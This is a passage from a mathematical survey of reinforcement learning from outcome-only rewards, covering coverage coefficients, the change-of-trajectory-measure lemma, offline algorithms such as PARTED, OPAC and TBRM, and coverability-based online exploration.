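This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, whose bounds are tight in $H$ and $m$ but not in the number of states. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) summarises them as a lower bound of order $\sqrt{SAHn}$ and an upper bound of $\sqrt{Hn}$ times some polynomial in $S$ and $A$. The chain has $S=H$ states, so that polynomial can contribute several powers of $H$. The claim that segments don't matter is therefore safest for long episodes that revisit a few states many times. A written proof is closer to the chain, because its state is the text so far, which never repeats.

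### When the learner sees only the total

Everything so far relies on the learner seeing the trajectory. Without it, the learner doesn't know the visit counts, so the regression has labels but no coefficients. Zhuo and colleagues study this case, which they call fully bandit feedback. The learner submits a policy and observes only the total reward from running it, scaled to lie in $[0,1]$.

They prove that the regret can then be exponential in the horizon. Their hard environment works like a combination lock. At each step there are two states, which one can call "on track" and "off track". On track, one secret action keeps the learner on track and every other action sends it off track for good. At the last step, a learner that has chosen all $H$ secret actions gets a reward of 1 with probability slightly above one half. In all other cases the probability is exactly one half. If the learner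 sees only this reward, all wrong combinations look the same, and it faces a bandit problem with $A^H$ options of which one is slightly better. Its regret is at least of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{A^H n},\; n\big\}.$$

With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million possible action sequences. A learner that sees the states would know at which step it went off track. Each failure would rule out one action at one step, so it would need at most 20 episodes to find the way to the last step, where it would only have to compare two actions. The reward is equally uninformative for both learners, so the exponential gap comes entirely from seeing the states.

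The learner doesn't need the trajectory if the transition rule is known. It can compute the expected counts $d_\pi$ of its policy and regress the totals on them, which is the linear bandit described earlier. The labels are noisier because they also vary with the random path, but the number of episodes needed remains polynomial. Either way, the learner must be able to determine, at least on average, which states and actions produced the total.

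For unknown transitions, Zhuo and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is about $(Ak)^H\sqrt n$, up to polynomial factors, where $k$ is the number of states per step. This is terrible but much better than treating each of the $A^{Hk}$ deterministic policies as a separate option, which would give $A^{Hk/2}\sqrt n$. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. To compare two actions in some state, it behaves randomly until that step, tries each of the actions there, and follows its best guesses afterwards. The difference in average totals is then

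$$q \times (\text{difference in value between the two actions}),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the random behaviour reaches the state at all. The learner can't pick out the episodes that reached it, so all the others dilute the comparison. Since $q$ can shrink by a factor of $A$ with every step, the dilution can be exponential.

Some structured problems are easier. Suppose a seller has $k$ items in stock and makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to $H$ customers in turn. The state is the remaining stock, which can only fall, and the seller knows that a higher price makes a sale less likely. For such "ordered" problems, Zhuo and colleagues reduce the regret to $(H^2A/k)^k\sqrt n$, up to a constant raised to the power $k$ and smaller factors. This is exponential in the stock but not in the number of customers, and they show that some exponential dependence on $k$ is unavoidable. They also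 simulated a closely related problem, in which the learner sees up to 20 random values one after another and may keep at most two, three or four of them. Over two million episodes, a standard algorithm that received every state and reward had the lowest regret, but took roughly 6 to 13 times as long to run as the algorithms that received only totals.

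## Coverage: learning from recorded episodes

An offline learner has to evaluate policies that differ from the one that produced its records. A hospital's files, for example, show how patients fared under the treatments their doctors chose. Someone who wants to recommend a different course of treatment has to estimate its result from patients who each received only parts of it. The accuracy of this estimate depends on coverage, meaning how often the records contain what the new policy would do.

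With step rewards, the records need only contain each part of the new policy's behaviour somewhere. If each episode has only a single score, the records seem to need the whole course of that behaviour from beginning to end, which is a far stronger requirement. Much of the offline theory is about whether this stronger requirement is necessary.

### Two measures of coverage

Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $d^\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that it produces the whole trajectory $\tau$. If the behaviour policy $\mu$ produced the records, the state-action coverage and the trajectory coverage of $\pi$ are

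$$C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi) = \max_h \sup_{s,a} \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{d_h^\mu(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi) = \sup_\tau \frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^\mu(\tau)}.$$

Smaller values mean better coverage. A value of 1 means that $\pi$ behaves exactly as the data collector did, and an infinite value means that $\pi$ does something that never appears in the records. The transition probabilities cancel in the trajectory ratio, leaving a product of $H$ factors $\pi_h(a_h \mid s_h)/\mu_h(a_h \mid s_h)$, which can easily grow exponentially with $H$.

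Suppose again that the data collector on the chain of $H$ steps picks each of the two actions with probability 1/2. The best policy takes the right action at every step with probability 1, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star) = 1/(1/2) = 2$ for any $H$. The collector produces the complete best sequence with probability $2^{-H}$, so $C_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi^\star) = 2^H$, which is about $10^{15}$ for $H = 50$. Among 10,000 recorded episodes of that length, the right action at each step would appear about 5,000 times, but the complete best sequence would almost certainly not appear.

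$C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$. The probability of visiting a state-action pair is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that pass through it, and a ratio of two sums can't exceed the largest ratio of their corresponding terms.

To see why outcome labels seem to need trajectory coverage, let $\hat r$ be the learner's estimate of the step rewards, let $f = \hat r - r^\star$ be its error, and write $f(\tau)$ for the sum of the errors along a trajectory. A learner with step rewards can make $f$ small at every pair that is common in the data, and $\pi$ visits each pair at most $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)$ times as often as the data do. A learner with outcome labels knows only that $f(\tau)$ is small on recorded trajectories. The obvious way to carry this over to $\pi$ is

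$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(\tau)^2] \le C_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi)\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)^2],$$

which on the chain allows the squared error to grow by a factor of $2^H$. According to Jia and colleagues, this was the conventional reason for thinking outcome supervision fundamentally harder, and it led to a lot of spending on step-by-step labels.

### Turning totals into step rewards

Jia and colleagues showed that state-action coverage is enough. Their learner has exact totals in $[0,1]$ and a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions that contains the true one. It picks the candidate whose totals fit the labels best:

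$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(Y_i - \sum_{h=1}^H r_h(s_h^i, a_h^i)\Big)^2.$$

This is the regression on visit counts from the previous section, extended to any class of reward functions. Let $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ be the value that $\pi$ would have if $\hat r$ were the true reward. Their Theorem 1 is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

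$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. To know the value of $\pi$ within $\varepsilon$, a learner thus needs on the order of $H^3 C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi) \log|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ does not appear.

The theorem gives a way to convert data with outcome rewards into data with step rewards. The learner splits its records in two and fits $\hat r$ on one half. It then labels every state and action in the other half with the estimate $\hat r_h(s_h,a_h)$, and runs any offline algorithm for step rewards on the labeled records. The final policy's loss is at most that algorithm's usual loss plus an error of the size given in Theorem 1.

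This last step requires records that cover every policy the algorithm might output, because the algorithm tends to select policies for which $\hat r$ is too high. Suppose that the collector on the chain always takes the right action at step 1 and varies its actions only afterwards. The records cover the best policy but contain nothing about the wrong action at step 1. The fitted reward for that action could be anything, and if it is high, the algorithm will choose the action. Jia and colleagues therefore also adapt an algorithm that guards against overestimates and needs coverage of only the best policy.

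Even with step rewards, an offline learner needs on the order of $C_{\mathrm{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case, so some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. The conversion's bound has the right dependence on coverage, but its powers of $H$ may be larger than necessary.

### Errors that cancel

Theorem 1 rests on what Jia and colleagues call the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. If $\pi$ and $\mu$ choose actions by looking only at the current state, and $f(\tau)$ lies in $[-1,1]$, then

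$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(\tau)^2] \;\lesssim\; H^3\, C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)^2].$$

This is surprising because a small sum can consist of large errors with opposite signs. As the previous section explained, such errors are harmless if they cancel on every trajectory and dangerous if they cancel only on the recorded ones. For an example that looks dangerous, take

$$f_1(1) = c, \quad f_1(0) = -c, \quad f_2(1) = -c, \quad f_2(0) = c,$$

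with no error at later steps. If the first two actions are the same, the errors cancel. If they differ, the total is off by $2c$ in one direction or the other. But a collector who picks actions independently picks different ones half of the time, so $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)^2] = 2c^2$, and with enough data the fit would reject this $\hat r$.

For the chain one can do the whole calculation. Let $m_h$ be the average of the two errors at step $h$, let $g_h$ be half their difference, and let $M$ be the sum of all the $m_h$. The collector's choices are independent, so products of errors from different steps average out and

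$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)^2] = M^2 + \sum_{h=1}^H g_h^2.$$

Every term on the right is a square, so the terms cannot cancel. A policy with a fixed action at each step has the error $M \pm g_1 \pm \dots \pm g_H$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this error is at most $H+1$ times the right-hand side. For $H = 50$, moving from the recorded data to any other policy multiplies the squared error by at most 51, compared with a factor of $10^{15}$ under trajectory coverage.

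In a general environment the steps are not independent, so the proof by Jia and colleagues uses the Markov property instead. Given a state $s$ that many recorded trajectories pass through at step $h$, the part of a trajectory before $s$ (the prefix) is independent of the part after it (the suffix). Suppose the suffix error varied a lot between trajectories. Prefixes would then often be paired with suffixes whose errors they don't offset, so the total error would often be large, which contradicts the good fit. More precisely, let $L(\eta)$ be the probability under $\mu$ that the total error satisfies $|f(\tau)| \ge \eta$. If no single value lies within $\eta$ of the suffix error with probability at least $1-p$, then a trajectory through $s$ has a total error above $\eta$ with probability at least $p$. At any one step, the collector therefore visits such states with probability at most $L(\eta)/p$.

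The same holds for prefixes. At a "good" state $s$, then, the error accumulated so far is nearly always close to some number $b(s)$, and the error still to come is close to $-b(s)$. When a trajectory moves from a good state $s$ to a good state $s'$, the accumulated error changes from about $b(s)$ to about $b(s')$, so the error of the step between them must be

$$f(s,a) \approx b(s') - b(s).$$

Along a trajectory these differences add up to $b$ at the end minus $b$ at the start. Both are zero, so the total is zero whichever states the trajectory visits in between. Errors that cancel in the data have this form, so they also cancel under any policy that stays in good states. Allowing for the approximations, Jia and colleagues bound the total error on a trajectory that stays in good states by $5H\eta$.

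The policy $\pi$ may also stray into bad transitions. At each step it does so at most $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)$ times as often as the collector, and adding this up over the steps gives a factor of $H C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)$. The result is

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(|f(\tau)| \ge \eta\big) \le 33\, H\, C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\; \mathbb{P}_\mu\big(|f(\tau)| \ge \eta/(15H)\big).$$

Using squared errors turns the $15H$ into $225H^2$, which explains the $H^3$ in the lemma. The constant in front is $33 \times 225 = 7425$, which is too large for this version of the lemma to be useful in estimating how many records a real project needs.

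A few months later, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, found a much shorter proof with a smaller factor. Let $\bar f(s_h)$ be the average error that the data collector accumulates from state $s_h$ onwards, and let

$$\Delta_h = f(s_h,a_h) + \bar f(s_{h+1}) - \bar f(s_h)$$

be the amount by which step $h$ changes the forecast. The total error is $f(\tau) = \bar f(s_1) + \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_H$. By the Markov property, each $\Delta_h$ averages to zero under $\mu$ whatever happened before step $h$, so the changes are uncorrelated. With a fixed starting state,

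$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)^2] = \bar f(s_1)^2 + \sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_\mu[\Delta_h^2].$$

This is the formula for the chain again, with $\bar f(s_1)$ in the place of $M$ and $\Delta_h^2$ in the place of $g_h^2$. Each step can now be carried over from $\mu$ to $\pi$ by itself, and the outcome is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(\tau)]\big)^2 \le H\, C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)^2].$$

The left side is the square of the average error rather than the average of the squared error. This is enough for Theorem 1 because a policy's value is an average. The new inequality reduces the theorem's $H^3$ to $H$.

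Yuan and colleagues also prove a finer version that replaces the largest coverage ratio with the ratio's average under $\pi$. Poor coverage of a rare situation does little damage to a policy's value, and the average reflects this. For example, if $\pi$ visits some pair 1% of the time, the collector visits it 0.01% of the time, and the two otherwise behave alike, then $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is 100 but the average ratio is only about 2.

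### When recorded actions depend on the past

Both proofs fail if the collector's actions depend on more than the current state. The simplest case is again the collector who always repeats the step 1 action at step 2. Both actions still appear half of the time at every step, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is still 2. But the dangerous error from above now cancels on every recorded trajectory, while a policy that takes action 1 and then action 0 has an error of $2c$. Since the recorded error is zero, multiplying it by any multiple of $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ cannot bound the policy's error. The proof by Yuan and colleagues fails because it claims that $\Delta_2$ averages to zero whatever happened earlier, whereas here the action at step 1 determines $\Delta_2$, which always equals $-\Delta_1$.

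Data like this can arise by accident. Suppose one hospital always treats aggressively and another always treats cautiously. Each hospital's policy meets the condition, but the pooled file doesn't, because an aggressive first treatment predicts an aggressive second one. On the chain, the pooled file would contain only the sequences of all zeros and all ones. We could work out from their totals how many of the right actions are ones, but not where they are in the sequence.

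Adding the hospital to the state restores the Markov property, but the records then contain no cautious treatment in any state of the aggressive hospital, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is infinite for every policy that mixes the two styles there. This value correctly reflects the lack of data. The coefficient was misleadingly small before only because the state omitted the hospital, which influenced the actions.

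### Pessimism: PARTED and OPAC

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed PARTED, the first offline algorithm with a guarantee for total rewards, in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward*, which predates the lemma. PARTED fits step rewards to the totals by least squares, then plans backwards from the last step, subtracting a penalty from the estimated value where data are scarce. If step rewards lie in $[0,1]$, and rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, its loss is on the order of $dH^3/\sqrt n$. Xu and colleagues compare this with $dH^2/\sqrt n$ for a similar algorithm that sees step rewards, so learning from totals takes $H^2$ times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

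The analysis of the neural-network version of PARTED assumes that the features of whole trajectories vary in every direction (formally, that the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix stays above a positive constant). This assumption is strong because it in effect requires enough information to identify every step reward. It fails on the chain for any dataset if the features only mark which action occurred at which step. The lemma of Jia and colleagues shows that comparing policies requires less information.

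Ren and Xie combine the lemma with pessimism in their algorithm OPAC, short for Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic. It works in rounds. In round $k$ it has a policy $\pi_k$, and it begins by choosing a Q-function $f \in \mathcal{F}$ and a reward function $r \in \mathcal{R}$ together, so as to minimise the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[f_h(s_h,\pi_k) - f_h(s_h,a_h)\big]}_{\text{advantage of } \pi_k \text{ over the data}} \;+\; \beta \times (\text{Bellman error of } f \text{ under } r) \;+\; \beta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Big(Y - \sum_h r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

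Here $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the records, and $f_h(s,\pi_k)$ is the average of $f_h$ over the actions that $\pi_k$ would take in $s$. The last term keeps the rewards consistent with the outcome labels. The Bellman error, with the correction for random transitions from the first section, keeps the Q-function consistent with those rewards. The weight $\beta$ sets how strictly the Q-function and rewards must fit the data.

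The first term makes OPAC pessimistic. If $f$ is the true Q-function of $\pi_k$, this term estimates $J(\pi_k) - J(\mu)$, the amount by which $\pi_k$ outperforms the data-collecting policy $\mu$. By minimising it, OPAC picks a pair that gives the lowest estimate of this difference among those that fit the data reasonably well.

OPAC then improves the policy by moving probability towards actions with a high $f_k$, the Q-function it has just chosen:

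$$\pi_{k+1,h}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{k,h}(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(f_{k,h}(s,a)/\eta\big).$$

A large $\eta$ makes the changes gradual. The final policy, after $K$ rounds, is to pick one of the $K$ policies at random at the start of each episode and follow it until the episode ends.

In the earlier example, the collector never takes the wrong action at step 1. The conversion method fits a single reward function, and if that function overestimates the unseen action's reward, nothing corrects the error. OPAC refits the rewards for every policy. Once $\pi_k$ puts much weight on the unseen action, the pessimistic fit assigns that action a low reward, and the next update moves away from it. The low reward does not worsen the fit because no record contradicts it. Too low an estimate for $\pi_k$ does no harm, because comparing $\pi_k$ with the best policy requires the fitted rewards and Q-functions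 to be accurate only on the states and actions the best policy visits, so only $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)$ matters.

For step rewards in $[0,1]$, enough rounds, and function classes that contain what they should, Ren and Xie prove a loss of order

$$H^2 \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)}{n}}$$

up to logarithms, or $H^4 C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The next table converts the earlier results to the same scale by replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon/H$ where the original has totals in $[0,1]$.

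| Method | Order of $n$ for step rewards in $[0,1]$ | What the records must cover |
|---|---|---|
| PARTED with $d$ linear features (Xu and colleagues) | $d^2H^6/\varepsilon^2$ | The features of whole trajectories |
| Conversion to step rewards (Jia and colleagues) | $H^5 C_{\mathrm{sa}} \log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$, plus the needs of the algorithm that follows | Every policy that the algorithm might output |
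| The same with the sharper lemma (Yuan and colleagues) | $H^3 C_{\mathrm{sa}} \log\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$, plus the needs of the algorithm that follows | Every policy that the algorithm might output |
| OPAC (Ren and Xie) | $H^4 C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)/\varepsilon^2$, times the logarithms of the class sizes | The best policy |

When Ren and Xie match OPAC's rate to their lower bound of order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, they count $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ among the logarithmic factors, although on the chain it is proportional to $H$. Including it makes OPAC's guarantee on the chain of order $H^5/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of $H above the lower bound. This gap probably comes from the analysis rather than the problem, because plain regression reaches the lower bound on the chain, the same example used to prove it. Ren and Xie show that regression works about as well with noisy labels as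 with exact ones, and the chain has no transitions to learn, so the third row of the table gives $H^3 \times H = H^4$.

### How much the other assumptions matter

All these guarantees assume that the outcome is a sum of rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. Suppose a task on the chain gives a bonus whenever the actions at steps 1 and 2 agree. If the collector picks actions at random, both actions at step 1 have the same average bonus, as do both actions at step 2. The regression therefore gives both actions the same reward at each step and misses the benefit of matching them, however many episodes there are.

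Including the previous action in the state fixes this. The bonus then depends only on the current state and action, but step 2 has four state-action combinations instead of two, and each occurs a quarter of the time. $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)$ therefore rises from 2 to 4. If the reward depends on the last $k$ actions, the state has to include all of them and coverage worsens to $2^{k+1}$, which is tolerable only when $k$ is small.

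Realizability matters more when coverage is poor. Ren and Xie require $\mathcal{R}$ to contain the true reward exactly, but they allow the Q-functions a squared error of $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$. This error adds a loss of order $\sqrt{H\, C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)\, \varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}}$, which more data cannot remove. With 100 steps and $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star) = 100$, a typical error of 0.01 in the Q-function can add a loss of order 1.

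Completeness is easier to avoid. The reward regression of Jia and colleagues doesn't require it, although the algorithm that receives the converted data may. OPAC does require it. TBRM, the algorithm of Yuan and colleagues, avoids it when transitions are deterministic. Older methods square the Bellman error of each step, but TBRM adds up the errors along a trajectory and squares the sum. The sum depends on the step rewards only through their total, so TBRM needs only an outcome label. The sharper lemma then guarantees that a small squared sum on the recorded data implies a good policy, at least for an objective that also penalises moving too far from a reference model.

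### When the state is the whole text

Yuan and colleagues designed TBRM for language models, and this is where the theory has its main weakness. They take the state to be the prompt together with all the tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time) so far. At the last step, the state and action together are then the entire answer. The coverage ratio at that step is the trajectory ratio, and since $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ can never exceed $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$, the two are equal:

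$$C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi) = C_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi).$$

The lemma does not help in this case, and the trivial inequality with $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ is even better by a factor of $H$. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in token-level training, state-action coverage essentially reduces to trajectory coverage. The same happens on the chain if we describe each state by the full list of earlier actions. The task and the records do not change, but $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)$ rises from 2 to $2^H$.

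The size of the coverage coefficient depends on how close the recorded policy is to the target. Suppose the target always writes one particular answer of 1,000 tokens. If the recorded policy gives each of those tokens a probability of 99%, the coefficient is $0.99^{-1000}$, or about 23,000. At 90% it is about $6 \times 10^{45}$. For a fixed probability per token, the coefficient grows exponentially with the length of the answer, so a bound that is polynomial in $H$ and $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ can still be exponential in $H$.

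The comparison with step rewards is also mostly uninformative when a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and nothing else. The true step reward is then zero until the last token, where it equals the outcome, so records with step rewards contain the same information as records with outcome labels. Learning from outcomes is therefore no harder than learning from step rewards in this case, but this is not evidence about whether having someone check each line of the reasoning helps.

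The experiments by Yuan and colleagues do not settle the matter either. They trained two small open models on about 17,400 mathematics problems. With four sampled answers per problem, the larger model reached 30.5% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students, when trained with TBRM, and 28.9% with the popular method GRPO. This is good evidence that TBRM trains well. But they sampled new answers from the current model at every training step, so the data always came from a policy close to the one they were improving. The experiments therefore did not test TBRM under poor coverage, and they provide little evidence about whether it could learn from an archive of another model's answers.

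However, learning can still be possible when $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is huge. The coefficient is a worst case over all error functions, and a learner with a small class $\mathcal{R}$ can make only some of those errors. On the chain with full histories as states, a learner who knows that rewards depend only on the step and the action can run the same regression as before, and its squared error still grows by a factor of at most $H+1$. Ren and Xie mention that one could replace $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ with a measure restricted to the functions in the learner's class, though they use the classical version for simplicity.

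For text, this suggests looking for a summary that contains everything relevant to the reward. In an algebra problem, the current equation might be enough, since many different derivations lead to the same equation and their records could be pooled. But the lemma also requires that the recorded actions depend on the past only through the summary. A language model that chose substitution early in a solution may well stick with it whatever the current equation is, much like the collector who repeats the step 1 action. A short summary may therefore fail to satisfy the Markov property. Using the full text as the summary avoids this problem, but coverage then becomes exponential. Jia and colleagues expect their bounds to be most useful in areas such as robotics, where the machine's physical state can serve as the summary.

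## Exploration: when the learner gathers its own episodes

An online learner starts with no data, and what its data will cover depends on policies it hasn't chosen yet. A theorem about online learning therefore can't assume good coverage the way offline theorems do. It has to start from how hard the environment is for any learner to cover.

### Coverability

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call this property coverability. It is the best coverage that someone with perfect knowledge of the environment could arrange. For a set $\Pi$ of policies,

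$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\; \max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,h}\; \sup_{s,a} \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

$C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ uses the same ratio as $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$. But $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ measures how well existing records cover one target policy, whereas $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ uses the best possible data distribution $\mu_h$ and requires it to cover every policy in $\Pi$. If $\mu_h$ had to cover only the best policy, it could be that policy's own data distribution, and the coefficient would always be 1, however hard the policy is to find.

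Xie and colleagues prove that an equivalent formula is

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \max_h \sum_{s,a} \max_{\pi\in\Pi} d_h^\pi(s,a).$$

The smallest ratio with which a single distribution $\mu_h$ can cover every policy at step $h$ is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the highest probability with which any policy reaches that pair. If $\mu_h$ covers every policy with a ratio of at most $C$, then each of these highest probabilities is at most $C\mu_h(s,a)$. Because $\mu_h$ sums to 1, their sum is at most $C$. A distribution proportional to the highest probabilities attains this bound.

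The chain has one state per step, and for each of the two actions, some policy takes it with certainty, so $C_{\mathrm{cov}} = 1 + 1 = 2$. The combination lock from the section on recovering rewards, with two actions per step, has four state-action pairs at each step after the first, since the learner is either on or off track. For each pair, some policy reaches it with certainty, so $C_{\mathrm{cov}} = 4$. A collector who acts at random, however, is on track at the last step and takes the secret action there with probability only $2^{-H}$.

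The next table compares the two measures. In its third row, the state is one of 1,000 equally likely values at every step, whatever the learner does.

| Environment, two actions per step | $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)$ for a random collector | $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ for all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 2 |
| Combination lock | $2^H$ | 4 |
| 1,000 random states per step | 2 | 2 |
| Chain whose state lists all earlier actions | $2^H$ | $2^H$ |

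The third row has 2,000 state-action pairs, but no policy can reach any of them with probability above 1/1,000. Xie and colleagues show more generally that details outside the learner's control never increase $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. In the last row, the learner controls the extra detail, which is a list of its own actions. Every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so coverability is exponential. Text that a language model writes has the same structure. $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ never exceeds the number of policies in $\Pi$, so it can still be small if $\Pi$ is small.

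### Why low coverability makes exploration possible

The learner isn't given the ideal distribution, and Xie and colleagues show that it doesn't need it. They analyse GOLF, an algorithm that Jin and colleagues published in 2021 for learning with step rewards. Before each episode, GOLF discards every candidate Q-function whose Bellman error on the data so far is too large. It then picks the remaining candidate with the highest predicted return from the starting state, and runs the policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value under that candidate.

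If the forecast is correct, the policy is at least as good as the best one. If the forecast is too high, the candidate must have a Bellman error somewhere along the policy's path. Earlier policies must have rarely visited that place, because otherwise GOLF would already have discarded the candidate.

Coverability limits how often this can happen. Call a state-action pair "new" until past policies' probabilities of reaching it add up to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\mu_h(s,a)$. The next policy can add at most the same amount again, so the expected number of visits to a pair while it is new is at most $2C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\mu_h(s,a)$. Summed over all pairs at one step, this is at most $2C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. On the lock, that means at most eight expected visits per step, however many episodes the learner runs. For pairs that are no longer new, the past data are informative enough to keep the errors small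 on average.

With the total reward in $[0,1]$, GOLF needs on the order of $H^2 C_{\mathrm{cov}} \log|\mathcal{F}|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The number of states does not appear in this bound, but GOLF requires Bellman completeness.

### Exploring with outcome labels

Chen and colleagues adapt this approach to outcome labels. Their learner has a class $\mathcal{F}$ of Q-functions, a class $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions and a helper class $\mathcal{G}$ that contains the one-step backups. To see how well a reward function $r$ explains the labels in its data $\mathcal{D}$, it computes $L_{\mathrm{RM}}(r)$, the same sum of squared gaps between labels and predicted totals that Jia and colleagues minimise. It measures how well a Q-function $f$ fits together with $r$ by

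$$L_{\mathrm{BE}}(f;r) = \sum_{h=1}^H \Big[E_h(f_h,f_{h+1};r) - \min_{g_h\in\mathcal{G}_h} E_h(g_h,f_{h+1};r)\Big],$$

where $E_h(g_h,f_{h+1};r)$ adds up, over all episodes in $\mathcal{D}$, the squared gap between $g_h$ and a noisy target. The target is the guessed reward at step $h$ plus the highest value that $f_{h+1}$ gives to any action in the next state. The subtraction is the correction for random transitions from the first section. In each round, the learner chooses the pair $(f,r)$ that maximises

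$$\lambda \max_a f_1(s_1,a) \;-\; L_{\mathrm{BE}}(f;r) \;-\; L_{\mathrm{RM}}(r),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the forecast relative to the fit. This is the mirror image of OPAC, which looks for the lowest plausible estimate because it can't collect more data. An online learner can afford the highest plausible forecast because it will run the policy and find out.

The learner then runs $H$ episodes with the policy $\pi_t$ that is greedy for the chosen $f$. In episode $h$ of the round, it follows $\pi_t$ for the first $h$ steps and a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the rest. The reference policy need not be good, and could take the same action everywhere.

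On the three-step chain with $\theta = (1,0,1)$ and exact totals, suppose $\pi_t$ always takes action 1 and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ always takes action 0. The three episodes have actions (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), with totals 1.6, 1.4 and 1.6. Each episode differs from the one before in a single action, so the differences between totals show that switching from action 0 to action 1 loses 0.2 at step 2 and gains 0.2 at step 3. Running $\pi_t$ three times would have given a total of 1.6 each time.

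The switch also takes care of a problem from the previous section, where pooling the files of two hospitals created correlations that let errors cancel. An online learner's data are always pooled, because they come from a long series of different policies. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by analysing each policy separately. Let $e = r - r^\star$ be the error of a reward function, $e(\tau)$ its sum along a trajectory, and $\bar e(s_h)$ the average error that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would accumulate from $s_h$ onwards, with $\bar e$ set to zero at the start and the end. As in the proof by Yuan and colleagues, let

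$$\Delta_h = e_h(s_h,a_h) + \bar e(s_{h+1}) - \bar e(s_h).$$

Then for any policy $\pi$,

$$\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta_h^2] \;\le\; 4\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\pi\text{ for }h\text{ steps, then }\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e(\tau)^2\big].$$

This holds because, after $h$ steps of $\pi$, the expected total error is the error so far plus $\bar e(s_{h+1})$. If the total error is usually small, so is this expectation. $\Delta_h$ is the difference between two such expectations, one for a switch after step $h$ and one for a switch after step $h-1$. The right side contains only whole-trajectory errors, which can be observed from the labels. The left side separates the errors by step, so the counting argument for new state-action pairs applies again.

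The remaining part of the proof splits the overestimate of a policy's value:

$$\max_a f_1(s_1,a) - J(\pi_t) = \sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[f_h(s_h,a_h) - (\mathcal{T}_r f)_h(s_h,a_h)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[e(\tau)\big].$$

GOLF's analysis measures Bellman errors under the true reward. With outcome labels, those errors can be large even when the policy is excellent, because the learner's guess $r$ of the reward may be 0.1 too high at one step and 0.1 too low at another. Chen and colleagues therefore measure Bellman errors under $r$ and account for the inaccuracy of $r$ in a separate term, where such opposite errors cancel.

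### How many episodes it takes

Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues requires realizability and completeness for every reward function in $\mathcal{R}$. If $d$ parameters describe each class, so that the logarithm of its size is about $d$, and the total reward lies in $[0,1]$, the algorithm needs about

$$H^2 C_{\mathrm{cov}}\, d/\varepsilon^2 \;\text{ rounds, or }\; H^3 C_{\mathrm{cov}}\, d/\varepsilon^2 \;\text{ episodes.}$$

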